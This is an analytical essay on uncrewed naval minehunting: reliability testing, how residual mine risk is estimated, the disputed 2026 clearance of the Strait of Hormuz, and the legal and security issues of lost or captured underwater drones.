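Keeping old minehunters in service uses money and sailors that a navy may need for the new boats, and it keeps crews in danger. But new systems tend to break most often in their first years, so that is when a navy most needs a backup. A sensible compromise would be to keep one or two crewed ships in the region until the new boats have met a stated availability target at sea.

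### Repairs, launching gear and better tests

Maintenance limits how much a vessel can do, even one that rarely fails. For the cancelled minehunter, shore-based staff did more than 4,000 hours of maintenance over six months to support about 108 hours of minehunting, or roughly 38 hours of maintenance for each hour of minehunting. According to Connell, the current package needs about four hours of maintenance before a mission and another 90 minutes to calibrate its positioning and sonar.

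A crew with clear manuals, spare parts and the training to use them can return a vessel to service without waiting for the manufacturer. Being able to make repairs also matters for national self-reliance. Many participants in the Australian survey wanted more domestic and allied parts, but even a navy that owns every part of a vessel depends on the manufacturer if only the manufacturer's engineers can repair it.

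Launching and recovering a vessel deserve as much attention as the vessel itself. The cancelled minehunter rolled and swung violently in its mother ship's wake, which damaged both the minehunter and the handling gear. Designers can reduce such damage by testing the vessel and ship together in waves and by giving the ship a second way to lift the vessel. A backup crane may help the mission more than carrying an extra vessel would.

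Vessels also need sensors that monitor their own equipment. After the noise generator failed unnoticed in 2019, DOT&E recommended adding a sensor to check its output. With such a sensor, an operator could have stopped or repeated the run instead of counting the area as swept.

A short test can't establish that a vessel is reliable. To be 90 percent confident that a boat averages at least 75 hours between failures, a navy would have to run it for about 173 hours without a failure. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 292 hours. The hours can be split among several boats if the boats are identical. Since 173 hours is about a week of continuous running, even a development programme of only a few months could include such a test.

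Tests should also include bad conditions. In the 2019 trial, safety rules prohibited work at night, and the boat started at the minefield. Safety boats accompanied it because a remote operator couldn't rely on its cameras and radar to show other vessels in time. The cancelled minehunter's operators had trouble identifying objects on the seabed in cloudy water. A commander can therefore infer little from success in clear water by day about how a vessel will perform in a muddy strait at night.

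The people who will use a vessel should help plan its tests. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the Navy didn't consistently include fleet organisations in planning the operational tests of new ships. GAO also recommends digital tools such as digital twins, detailed computer models of real systems, to find some faults before expensive trials at sea. But a model is unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody thought to include. The cancelled minehunter's sonar turned out to trail to one side of the vehicle, where it was more likely to snag the cables of moored mines.

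Before testing begins, a navy should publish what it will count as a failure, which hours it will count as operating time, and what result it requires. It would then be much harder to reach 192.5 hours by including time out of the water. The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, since an enemy who knew which mines the sweep boat couldn't set off could choose those. An enemy might also benefit from knowing how many boats are usually out of action, but would learn far less about how to defeat the boats from general reliability figures.

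The US Navy is planning a separate certification for the Indo-Pacific, where its last four crewed minehunters are based. It could publish the Bollinger boats' availability at sea before it decides on that certification.

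## How can anyone know that a sea lane is clear?

On 27 August 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, announced that US forces had cleared Iran's mines from the shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz. The same day, as Schuler reports, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which issues security notices to merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. Neither could be certain, because a navy can count the mines it has destroyed but can only estimate how many it has missed. That estimate depends on assumptions that outsiders usually can't check.

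### The share removed and the risk that remains

Percentage clearance is the share of the mines that a navy has removed. Risk is the chance that a ship sets off a mine and suffers a stated level of damage, such as enough to make it abandon its mission. Redmayne (1996), in *Evaluation of mine threat*, a report for NATO's undersea research centre, gives a simple formula for the risk to the first ship through a mined channel:

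risk = 1 − (1 − *W*/*C*)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of mines, *C* is the width of the channel, and *W* is roughly the width of the strip around the ship's track in which a mine would go off and do that much damage. If the strip is 50 metres wide and the channel 1,000 metres, a single mine has a 5 percent chance of damaging the ship, and ten mines together have a 40 percent chance.

Suppose a navy expects 10 mines in a lane, and each sonar pass finds 90 percent of the mines present. After the navy disposes of those found on the first pass, an average of 1 remains. A second pass reduces the average to 0.1 if the passes are independent, meaning that a mine missed the first time is no harder to find than any other. If the number of mines follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of scattered, unrelated objects, the chance that at least one remains is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent,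 and the risk to the first ship is 0.5 percent.

A commander could truthfully describe this lane as 99 percent cleared, as having almost a one-in-ten chance of still containing a mine, or as posing a 1-in-200 risk to the next ship. A navy that wants ships to sail will probably choose the last description. The risk to the next ship is a suitable measure for a warship that has to get through once, but a commercial lane has to be safe for every ship that follows. If one mine is left and ships spread out evenly across the channel, the chance that it damages at least one of the next 100 ships is over 99 percent. Hormuz averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025. In a lane that busy, the chance that any mine remains is a better guide to whether a ship will eventually hit one.

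The formula also assumes that every mine is ready to fire at the next ship. Many influence mines have a counter, which Redmayne calls a ship count. A mine set to ten lets nine ships pass and explodes under the tenth, so a few safe crossings are weak evidence that a lane is clear. Counters are a particular problem for minesweeping, because a pass with decoy gear may only lower the count from ten to nine. A minehunter that finds the mine can destroy it at any count.

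### Mines that the sonar cannot see

Repeated passes can miss the same mines, just as two similar sensors can. If the sonar can't detect two of the ten mines, for instance because they are buried in mud, two passes will miss both of them plus a small fraction of the other eight.

| Search | Mines left on average | Chance that at least one remains | Risk to the first ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, every mine visible | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
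| Two passes, a fifth invisible | 2.1 | 88% | 10% |
| Three passes, a fifth invisible | 2.0 | 87% | 10% |
| Two passes, a fifth invisible, then one pass with a different sensor | 0.2 | 19% | 1% |

The last row assumes that the other sensor finds 90 percent of whatever is left, including the mines that the sonar can't see.

The crew would have trouble noticing the problem from their own results. With a fifth of the mines invisible, they would find about seven on the first pass, probably one or none on the second, and almost certainly none on the third, so the lane would appear clear.

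A better check is to plant dummy mines in the lane without telling the operators where they are. If the navy plants 29 dummies and the search finds them all, the navy can be 95 percent confident that the search finds at least 90 percent of similar mines. But the dummies have to resemble the enemy's mines, because a test with dummies on top of the sand doesn't measure how well the search finds buried mines.

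### The number of mines to begin with

All these figures assume ten expected mines, a number that somebody has to supply. In *The Number of Mines is Less Than Infinity*, Rosenthal, a statistician at a US Navy research centre, criticises traditional methods that avoid supplying one by treating any number of mines as equally likely. He calculates that this supposedly neutral assumption gives almost the same results as expecting a quadrillion mines. Spread over all the world's oceans, that many mines would be about 0.6 metres apart.

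He would instead ask the staff whether they expect few or many mines, and how sure they are. Someone who saw a boat with room for ten mines laying them can answer confidently, but someone guessing what they would do in the enemy's place should give a wide range. The navy then updates the estimate with what the search finds, and repeats the clearance until the risk falls below its chosen level.

Rosenthal also wants a warning when the findings don't match the estimate. Suppose the staff expect ten mines, and a quick pass that should find half of them finds none. If both figures were right, the chance of this would be less than 1 percent. The staff have probably overestimated either the number of mines or the quality of the search, and they need to find out which, because a poor search may have left all ten mines in place.

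His approach makes better use of intelligence, but it also gives a commander under pressure an easy way to make a lane look safer. Halving the number of mines expected at the start also halves the number expected to remain, even if no one does any more searching. A navy should therefore record the starting estimate, who made it and on what evidence, before the search begins.

### Records that others can check

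The raw sonar data may contain the echo of a mine that was never marked as a contact. If the navy keeps the data, a second operator can look at it after the mission, and better software can search it again a year later. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, rested sonar operators found 79 percent of the main targets. Two such operators working separately would find about 96 percent if their misses were unrelated, but both would probably miss the faintest targets.

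A coverage map should record where the vehicle went and how well it searched each patch of seabed. Underwater vehicles can estimate their chance of detecting a mine-like object from the complexity of the seabed, according to *Planning Safe Paths through Hazardous Environments* (2018). A map based on such estimates would mark a field of boulders as poorly searched even if the vehicle had passed directly over it.

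Averages over a whole lane can hide these patches. *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2020) describes surveys in which a vehicle adjusted the distance between its tracks as it went. The average chance of missing a mine didn't improve, but the chance fell by 4.2 percent where the data were worst. The researchers left places with no sonar coverage out of this comparison and listed them separately. A navy should also publish both the chance of missing a mine in the areas it searched and the places it didn't cover, because a ship can hit a mine in a gap however good the search was elsewhere.

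The decision log needs an entry for every contact, with the sonar image, the software's score, the threshold in force, and who decided what to do. Entries for dismissed contacts matter most, because a mine mistaken for an oil drum remains in the water. The log should also include the condition of the equipment. When the American sweep boat's noise generator failed unnoticed in 2019, a record of its output would have shown which runs were invalid.

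One reader of Rosenthal's essay suggested mapping the seabed along essential routes in peacetime, so that in wartime a navy would only have to investigate what had changed. This would exclude most old anchors and drums from the start, but it would work less well where currents move the sand.

### Verification and accountability

Verifying a clearance requires different evidence from holding someone to account for it, although people often ask for "transparency" as if it provided both. Verification requires evidence of whether mines remain, while accountability requires evidence of who decided what, whether the decision was reasonable given what they knew, and who must answer for it.

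A second navy could verify a lane by surveying it again with its own sonar, without seeing the first navy's records. It would not learn who had skipped a strip or lowered a threshold in the first survey. A complete decision log could show that an officer had ignored a gap in the coverage map, but not whether the gap contained a mine.

The outcome is also a poor guide to blame. In the example with two good passes, a mine remains 9.5 percent of the time even though everyone has done their job. An officer may open a lane after half a search and every ship may still get through. Investigators therefore need a record of what the officer knew when the lane opened, because they can't reliably reconstruct it from memory after a ship has sunk.

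A named officer should declare the lane open in writing. The declaration should state the lane's boundaries, the types of mine the search could find, the estimated clearance, the kind of ship it applies to, and the date, so that the officer can answer for a specific claim. The owner of a tanker twice the size of the ship the navy had in mind would also know to ask for further clearance.

The declaration won't help if the deadline determines the acceptable risk. In *A new risk model for mine counter operations*, Craig (2020) describes the 2003 clearance of the Khawr Abd Allah, a waterway leading to Iraq. Planners estimated that the job would take about four weeks, but they got 24 hours because a British ship was waiting to deliver humanitarian supplies. They had to treat whatever risk remained after that time as acceptable. Opening the waterway may well have been right, since people needed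 the supplies. But a commander who accepts more risk for a good reason should state the higher risk, so that nobody takes an urgent decision to open a waterway as evidence that few mines remain.

### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards laid mines in the strait early in the fighting. They laid some of them in the Traffic Separation Scheme, a pair of lanes that separates ships travelling in opposite directions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the scheme in 1968.

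On 11 April two American destroyers passed through the strait. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a press release from Cooper's command, said US forces had begun "setting conditions" for clearing mines and that underwater drones would join in the coming days. Cooper promised to share a safe route with the shipping industry soon. Naval Today's *CENTCOM* (2026) reported that US officials believed Iran had laid some of the mines without tracking exactly where. On 17 April, a US Navy notice seen by Reuters (2026) told ships to consider avoiding the lanes because the threat was "not fully understood".

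In April, experts told Toropin and McHugh (2026) of the Associated Press that the clearance could take months, and it took four and a half. For most of that time, ships that did cross used other routes. In late May, JMIC's *Military Operations North of Musandam Peninsula* (2026) told mariners to avoid the traffic lanes.

The southern route, through Omani waters, opened first. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, the ship insurer Steamship Mutual (2026) passed on advice that this route was clear but the traffic lanes might contain "un-surveyed mines". A day later, JMIC's *Strait of Hormuz Open* (2026) told ships that they could use the southern route by day or night without coordinating with the US Navy. The IMO then organised the evacuation of 136 stranded ships with 2,900 seafarers by two routes that avoided the mines in the traffic lanes. It paused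 the effort when security worsened. Its Secretary-General said in a UN transcript that Iran operated the northern route, while Oman and the United States assisted with the southern one.

Iran had agreed in the memorandum to remove its own mines, but the agreement collapsed and Iran never removed them. The Americans kept clearing mines while both sides exchanged strikes.

### Who searched and who destroyed the mines

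The fullest account of the operation appeared in the Financial Times on 6 September. According to Stephen N R's summary, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, a small team of divers could approach in an inflatable boat, swim to the object, attach a charge and detonate it. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. Most of the work took place at night, and no American casualties were reported.

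Other accounts describe the disposal work differently. Binnie's *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* reports that Cooper credited Navy divers, SEALs and "US air power". Axios' *Trump* (2026), which cites two US officials for the clearance, reports that Navy underwater drones located more than 100 suspected mines and that the military hired private companies to remove or detonate them. These accounts could all be true, but nobody has published how many mines each group destroyed.

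The role of contractors affects accountability. A Navy diver who sets a charge has a commander who can answer for it. If a company's robot destroyed the wrong object, responsibility would depend on whether an officer had approved that target or had only hired the company to clear an area.

None of the published accounts describes a vessel that chose and destroyed mines by itself, as the submarine in the Australian study could. Where divers did the work, at least, a person was beside the object before it exploded. This is closer human involvement than any permission rule would provide, but it put that person next to an explosive charge in a war zone. Retired US Navy captain Bill Hamblet told the Financial Times that a diver usually has to approach the mine, "put a charge on it and destroy it". The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*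 quotes him and adds that the three US ships normally assigned to minehunting in the Gulf were still elsewhere during the summer.

Britain's team for Hormuz planned to keep its divers further from the mines. Its system consists of an underwater vehicle called Defender, an attachment called Viper that fixes a charge to the mine, and a device called Tornado that lets the crew fire the charge from a distance. "A fundamental principle of Explosive Ordnance Disposal is to use remote means whenever possible," one of the squadron's commanders said in a Royal Navy statement that Schuler quotes. A person watching through the vehicle's camera can still refuse to fire, so the system makes the diver safer with little loss of human control.

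Whichever method the Americans used, the divers went only to objects the search had already found, so they couldn't find any mine the robots had missed.

### The American claim and the doubts about it

President Trump announced on 25 August that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Cooper's statement two days later covered only the traffic lanes. In his video, transcribed by Grabien, he pointed out the lanes on a nautical chart. His statement is better than most such announcements because it names an officer and marks an area. But he called the lanes "free of Iranian sea mines" without stating a level of clearance.

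Cooper also didn't state how many mines his forces had removed, as Kazianis points out in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (2026). In May he had told Congress that airstrikes had eliminated more than 90 percent of Iran's stock of about 8,000 mines. Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) noted that he didn't disclose how many of Iran's mines were in the strait. Destroying stored mines makes it harder for Iran to lay more but doesn't remove those already in the water.

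Outside estimates of the number of mines laid differ by a factor of more than ten. In March, sources told Reuters that Iran had deployed about a dozen, according to gCaptain. In June, the IMO estimated that there were about 80 in key shipping lanes. In August, people familiar with allied governments' assessments told Bloomberg that Iran had laid 80 to 150 and that the Americans probably hadn't cleared them all. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) reports that American officials rejected this assessment, and that one person familiar with their position called the figures outdated.

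The table shows what each number would mean if the Americans had achieved 99 percent clearance, a figure chosen only for illustration, and if all the mines had been in the area they searched.

| Mines laid | Mines left on average | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 78% |

So the Americans and their allies could agree completely about the quality of the search and still disagree about whether the lanes were clear.

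Iran encouraged the doubts. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in the week of the announcements that only Iran knew where the mines were. If US officials are right that Iran didn't track all of them, even Iran may not know. On 31 August the Revolutionary Guards claimed that a supertanker using the southern route had struck two mines and caught fire. But by early September maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes during the whole conflict, and the Financial Times cited only one confirmed sighting of a mine, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Analysts found that satellite images didn't clearly support some of Iran's claims about where it had laid mines. Both governments have an interest in how dangerous the route appears, since Iran gains from exaggerating the threat and the United States gains from declaring it over.

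The day after Cooper's statement, the British military's shipping information service still showed on its map an area known to contain mines, according to Task & Purpose (2026). The service may have been waiting for evidence, or it may have kept the warning because being too cautious would do it less harm than being too optimistic.

### What shipowners believed

Shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times they were confident about the southern route but less sure about the rest of the strait. Their confidence in the south had a good basis, since more than 500 ships had used the southern channel in the 30 days before Trump's announcement, according to US officials who spoke to Axios. If none of 500 crossings ended in a mine strike, the risk per crossing was probably below 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The true danger could be higher if mines were set to detonate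 only after many ships had passed, or if they lay to one side of the track most ships follow. The crossings provide no evidence about the traffic lanes, which the ships had been avoiding.

Clearing the mines would not have brought all the ships back by itself. Iranian drones or missiles hit about 2 percent of the ships in the southern channel over the same 30 days, so crews there faced more danger from those weapons than from mines. War-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its pre-war price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. Insurers charge for all these dangers together, so the price is a poor measure of how much they believed the Navy's statements about mines.

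Iran could also lay new mines in a cleared lane. On 30 August, three days after Cooper's announcement, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that, according to the US military, were about to fire mines into the strait by rocket. A tanker executive pointed out that small boats cross Hormuz every night and that putting a mine back takes little effort. If there were a 1 percent chance each night of someone laying a mine unseen, the chance of at least one new mine would reach 26 percent within a month. A declaration that a lane is clear therefore goes out of date unless the navy watches the lane and keeps surveying it. Trump said the US Space Force was monitoring the strait, but although satellites may spot a boat laying mines, they can't see a mine on the seabed.

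### What the secrecy hides

The public doesn't know how many mines the Americans found, how much of the lanes they searched, or how often. It also doesn't know whether a second sensor checked the results, how many of the 100 or more suspected objects were harmless, or who approved each detonation. Without a count of the mines found, outsiders can't tell an operation that removed 80 from an equally careful one that found ten because Iran had laid only ten.

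Some secrecy was justified. Divers in inflatable boats would have been easy targets if Iran had known where they were working, and a map of poorly searched areas would have shown Iran where to lay more mines. Once the divers had left, these were weaker reasons to withhold the total number of mines destroyed or the percentage of the lanes searched. The Navy could also have shown its sonar data in confidence to an allied navy, which could then have confirmed the clearance publicly without revealing the gaps.

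European governments had offered to play this part. In June the leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland endorsed a multinational mission that could help reopen the strait, including through "verification of demining". *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East* (Schuler, 2026) reports that shipping associations had repeatedly warned that owners and insurers were unlikely to trust the reopening until someone had independently verified the routes. The support ship *Lyme Bay*, accompanied by a crewed German minehunter, had just reached the region with more than 270 people and autonomous minehunting systems.

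The mission depended on peace. *France eschews 'power struggle' with Iran to demine Hormuz* (Rose, 2026) reports that France insisted in early July that it needed the right political and security conditions. Within days, new attacks on ships had set the plan back, as Bloomberg's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026) reports. On 6 October a French rear admiral said that France's minehunting vessels and autonomous systems were "ready to go now". Three weeks later, Hilotin's *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* found that the mission hadn't launched and had no public start date. Iran had threatened an immediate response to any warship entering the strait. Iran and Oman were discussing a joint mine-clearing project, but shipowners might not treat a survey by the country that laid the mines as independent.

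The delay makes verification harder. If a European vehicle finds a mine in the traffic lanes, it could be one that the Americans missed or one that Iran has laid since. An analyst could check the summer's sonar data to see whether the mine was already there, but only if the Navy kept the data and its sonar could detect that mine.

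## What if a vessel is lost, captured or hacked?

On 8 September 2026, twelve days after the American commander declared the Hormuz shipping lanes clear, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released footage of an American underwater vehicle they had hoisted out of the sea near the strait. It was a 5.8-metre Dive-LD, and its American maker, Anduril, lists mine countermeasures among its uses. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reports that the Guards said they had trapped it. The Pentagon said only that an underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier while surveying the area, and that it was an older model with no sensitive data or classified sonar.

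TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* points out that nobody destroyed the Dive-LD before the Iranians retrieved it, which suggests that the Americans no longer knew where it was. Anduril confirmed the loss to TWZ and called the vehicle "attritable", meaning that its designers expect navies to lose some. The US Navy can afford such losses, since each vehicle costs about $2.5 million.

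The harm from losing a vessel goes beyond the price of the machine. A disposal vehicle that drifts away carries an explosive charge, and a fisherman may find it. An enemy could use the vehicle's sonar maps to find gaps in the search, and its recognition software to learn which mine shapes it tends to miss. The navy also loses the record of what the vessel did, which may be the only evidence that it blew up the wrong object.

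### Enough battery to get home

Many of the Australians who bought extra batteries for their submarine wanted it to get home. A fixed reserve may not be enough to ensure that. Suppose a vehicle that can run for ten hours at 3 knots is 6 nautical miles from its mother ship. It needs two hours to return in still water, but four against a current of 1.5 knots. If the planner has reserved a fifth of the battery for the trip, which is enough for two hours, the vehicle will stop halfway when it meets that current.

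The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. At 6 knots the vehicle would get home against the same current in an hour and twenty minutes, but it would use about 2.7 times as much energy as at 3 knots.

The vehicle should therefore keep recalculating the energy it needs to return, using the measured current, and turn back while it still has energy to spare. In this example, the current shortens the search by two hours, so the lane stays closed longer.

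Extra energy doesn't help if the motor fails. Designers can fit a weight that drops off when the power fails, so that the vehicle floats to the surface and its crew can find it, although an enemy could also find it there.

### A beacon that others can hear

A vehicle drifting steadily at 1 knot in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,800 square nautical miles after a day. A locator beacon greatly narrows the search, but anyone with a suitable receiver can also use it to track the vehicle.

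One compromise is a beacon that stays silent until it receives a coded signal. DiDonato's *Two Platforms for Two Missions* proposes something similar for an uncrewed missile submarine, which would wait underwater until a warship sent a sonar signal telling it to surface. Each code would work only once, so an enemy who recorded the signal couldn't reuse it. This method would work for a lost minehunter only if a friendly ship were already close enough for the signal to reach it, and others nearby may hear the reply.

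In peacetime an open beacon is usually better, because a passing crew can avoid the vehicle or report it. A vehicle carrying an explosive charge also needs a warning on its hull in the languages that local crews read.

### Making the charge harmless

Locking the charge is enough while the crew still expects to recover the vehicle. Once they have lost it, they need something more permanent.

A 1907 Hague convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them, and requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. The legal article *From technology to law* proposes a comparable rule for armed sea drones, which would have to neutralise themselves within an hour after their operators lose control or oversight.

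Applied literally, that rule would disable many underwater minehunters mid-mission, since they often spend more than an hour out of contact on purpose. It would make more sense to start counting the hour when the vehicle misses an agreed surfacing time or leaves its assigned area.

A lost minehunter shouldn't set off its charge to prevent capture, because it can't tell an enemy sailor from a fisherman who has pulled it up in his net, though DiDonato suggests that his missile submarine could blow up its own magazine for this purpose. Flooding a minehunter's hull is safer for people nearby, but it leaves the explosive on the seabed, where divers can reach it if the water is shallow. A better option is to permanently disable the firing circuit, for instance by draining its battery. A navy can avoid most of the problem by sending only unarmed vehicles on long searches and keeping the armed ones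 on a tether.

### Erasing secrets and keeping evidence

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that participants at the Australian workshop worried about adversaries compromising autonomous systems. For the mine vessel, participants wanted both transparency and the destruction of valuable data if it got lost. These wishes conflict because if a vessel damages a cable, gets lost and wipes its memory, nobody can establish what happened. A navy that fears being blamed for the damage may find that acceptable.

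Encryption removes much of the conflict. In public-key encryption, one key scrambles data and a different key unscrambles it. If the vessel carries only the first key, it can keep adding to its decision log, but a captor can't use that key to read the log. The navy keeps the second key ashore and can read the whole log if it gets the vessel back.

Maps and recognition software must be protected differently, because the vessel has to read them as it works. It can encrypt them with a key held in a memory chip that goes blank without power, and delete the key if someone opens the hull without authorisation. Deleting the key takes an instant, while overwriting a terabyte of sonar data can take hours. A skilled captor who reaches a running vessel may still extract the key before it is deleted, so the vessel should only carry maps of places it is going to search.

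A lost link alone shouldn't make a vessel delete its data. Acoustic links fail so often that crews would repeatedly recover vessels without the data they were sent to collect.

If a captor keeps the vessel, investigators can't use its log, however well protected it is. The vessel should send a short report of each detonation as soon as it can, with the time, the position, the contact number and the score. It can add a digital fingerprint of its log, a 32-byte number that changes if anyone alters an entry. The fingerprint takes about a quarter of a second to send on the 1,000-bit-per-second link used as an example earlier. If the navy gives the fingerprint to an outside body, neither a captor nor the navy can later change the log without being detected.

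### The glider that China took

On 15 December 2016 the crew of *Bowditch*, an unarmed American survey ship, was picking up two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (Cronk, 2016) gives the Pentagon's account. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship within about 500 yards of *Bowditch* launched a small boat, which took one of the gliders. The Americans demanded it back by radio. The Chinese crew replied that they were "returning to normal operations" and sailed away.

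The glider measured salinity, temperature and the speed of sound in water. The data were unclassified, although navies need such measurements to predict how far sonar will reach. Stewart, who covered the seizure for Reuters, reported that the glider was labelled in English as US property that should not be removed from the water.

China said it had removed the glider to protect passing ships, and returned it on 20 December. That explanation is hard to believe, because the owner was a few hundred yards away and about to collect it. Fravel (2016), in *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, considered the seizure purely political rather than an attempt to enforce a legal claim. BASIC's *China's UUV seizure was about undersea dominance* concluded that underwater vehicles are vulnerable during recovery. Having a crew nearby didn't protect this one, because they were unarmed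 and could do little except object.

### Warship, vessel or device?

The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning no other country had legal authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that immunity to warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. It defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline.

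Lawyers on both sides agreed that the glider wasn't a warship, because it had no crew, but they disagreed about whether it was a ship at all. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *China’s Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, argued that maritime treaties define vessels broadly. The international collision rules, for example, include every kind of watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Yan (2016), in *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*, replied that the US Navy uses such vehicles for reconnaissance and submarine warfare, not transport, so the glider was a "machine" or "military device" without immunity.

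Yan is right that the wording fits a glider badly. But the collision rules exist to stop ships hitting each other, so they are a poor guide to who may seize government property. Even if the glider was only a device, it doesn't follow that China could take it while its owner was trying to retrieve it.

The US Navy now claims more than Kraska and Pedrozo did. *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Navy, 2022) treats all of its unmanned systems as sovereign property, immune from foreign jurisdiction. It also allows the Navy to designate one as a US ship if an officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it, "by remote or other means". The Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts from six countries, also accepts that states may commission unmanned warships (Defense One, 2023). *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International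 Rules*, from the Chinese research group SCSPI, calls the handbook's position an egregious attempt to make international law unilaterally.

*From technology to law* also rejects the American reading, arguing that the convention requires a crew physically on board, so an uncrewed armed craft is legally closer to a mine or torpedo than to a warship. The craft might still have immunity because of its government function. Australia's navy avoids the question of whether uncrewed systems are warships by classifying them as "naval vessels", a broader category.

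The American reading works for a boat that sailors steer by radio, because the convention doesn't say where the crew has to be. But the case for calling a vessel a warship gets weaker as naval personnel have less control over it. When a minehunter spends hours out of contact, nobody is operating it, even remotely. Civilian contractors wouldn't count as a disciplined military crew either, which matters if private companies destroyed some of the mines at Hormuz, as US officials told Axios.

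Even with warship status, a minehunter would have limited freedom to work in another country's waters. Ships may cross a country's territorial sea under the right of innocent passage, but the American handbook lists survey work among the activities they may not carry out while doing so. In straits such as Hormuz, ships have a stronger right of transit, but they must proceed without delay, and a vessel searching the seabed in parallel lines doesn't. In peacetime, a navy therefore needs the coastal state's consent to hunt mines in its waters.

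Immunity protects a vessel from foreign police and courts, but not from an enemy in wartime. The United States and Iran were exchanging strikes in 2026, so an American legal protest over the Dive-LD would have been much weaker than the one over the glider. In December, *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, reported that the Guards had seized another American craft, a Corsair surface drone worth more than $1.5 million. According to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, US Central Command has said it foiled the Guards' attempt to take an American surface drone, though it isn't clear whether this was the same boat.

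### False orders and false positions

An attacker may be able to misuse a vessel without ever touching it, by sending it false orders or false navigation signals.

The main defence against false orders is authentication. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and the vessel ignores any message whose code doesn't match. The code can be short enough for an acoustic link. A four-byte code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker trying one every five seconds would need about 680 years to get through them all. Each message also needs a serial number, so that an old order doesn't work a second time.

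Every vessel should have its own cryptographic key. If the whole fleet shared one, a captor who extracted it from a single vessel could send orders to all the others. With separate keys, the navy can cancel the captured vessel's key and keep operating the rest of the fleet.

Authentication establishes who sent an order, but not whether the order is safe. It wouldn't have prevented the 2025 towing accident if, as Manson reports, an operator sent the command by mistake. A vessel should therefore also reject some orders from its own operators, such as an order to arm the charge near the surface or under tow. Other orders, such as removing a forbidden zone around a cable, could require two people. The list of restricted orders should be short and the crew should know it by heart, because a vessel that unexpectedly rejects an order can also be dangerous. The vessel should never reject an authenticated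 order to stop or to lock the charge.

False navigation signals could do more harm than a forged order, because the vessel may appear to be working normally. It could search the wrong strip of seabed, and the navy would then open a lane that nobody had searched. If an underwater vehicle's last position fix at the surface was false, the error would remain after it dived.

The vehicle can compare each satellite fix with its own estimate of how far it has travelled. If the estimate might be off by 330 metres after six hours, as in the earlier example, a fix 2 kilometres away is clearly suspect. A false fix 200 metres away would pass the test, but an error of that size is enough to leave a gap in a cleared lane. Comparing the sonar picture with an earlier map of the seabed could catch the smaller error if the seabed there has distinctive features.

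A vessel with no communications at sea could still be hacked, because someone could tamper with its software in port or at a supplier. DiDonato therefore goes too far in arguing that cyberattack on such a vessel would be "impossible". Without communications, the operator also has no way to stop the vessel. A navy does better to keep a few well-protected links and have the vessel ignore all other signals.

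### What do home-made parts protect against?

Australians who paid for more domestic and allied parts wrote about jobs, distance and distrust of allies. One feared that other customers would outbid Australia for foreign parts in a crisis. This is realistic because if a war made Australia need more minehunters, its allies would probably need more too.

Local production costs more per vessel when orders are small. If developing a sonar costs $50 million, that adds $5 million to the price of each vessel in a fleet of ten, but only $500,000 in a fleet of a hundred. Faults also take longer to find in a design with few users.

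The survey measured self-reliance by the share of parts from Australia and its allies, up to 60 percent. Suppose a vessel has 100 essential parts, and each part from other countries has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. With a 50 percent share, the chance that at least one part becomes unavailable that year is about 40 percent. Raising the share to 60 percent reduces that chance only to about 33 percent. Stocking a few years' supply of the parts most likely to become unavailable could help more and cost less, though batteries and some other parts deteriorate in storage.

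Building a part locally doesn't make it secure either. An Australian circuit board may contain foreign chips, and an Australian program may include code that strangers wrote. A navy has to inspect and test the chips and code wherever the final assembly took place.

When allies share a design, one country's loss of a vessel can also harm the others. TWZ reports that Anduril used its experience with the Dive-LD to develop Ghost Shark, a larger underwater vehicle whose first customer is the Australian navy. Iran has promised to reverse-engineer the captured Dive-LD and could pass what it learns to Russia or China. How much the two vehicles have in common isn't public, but Australia may have to deal with the consequences of a loss in a war zone even though it had no control over the vehicle.

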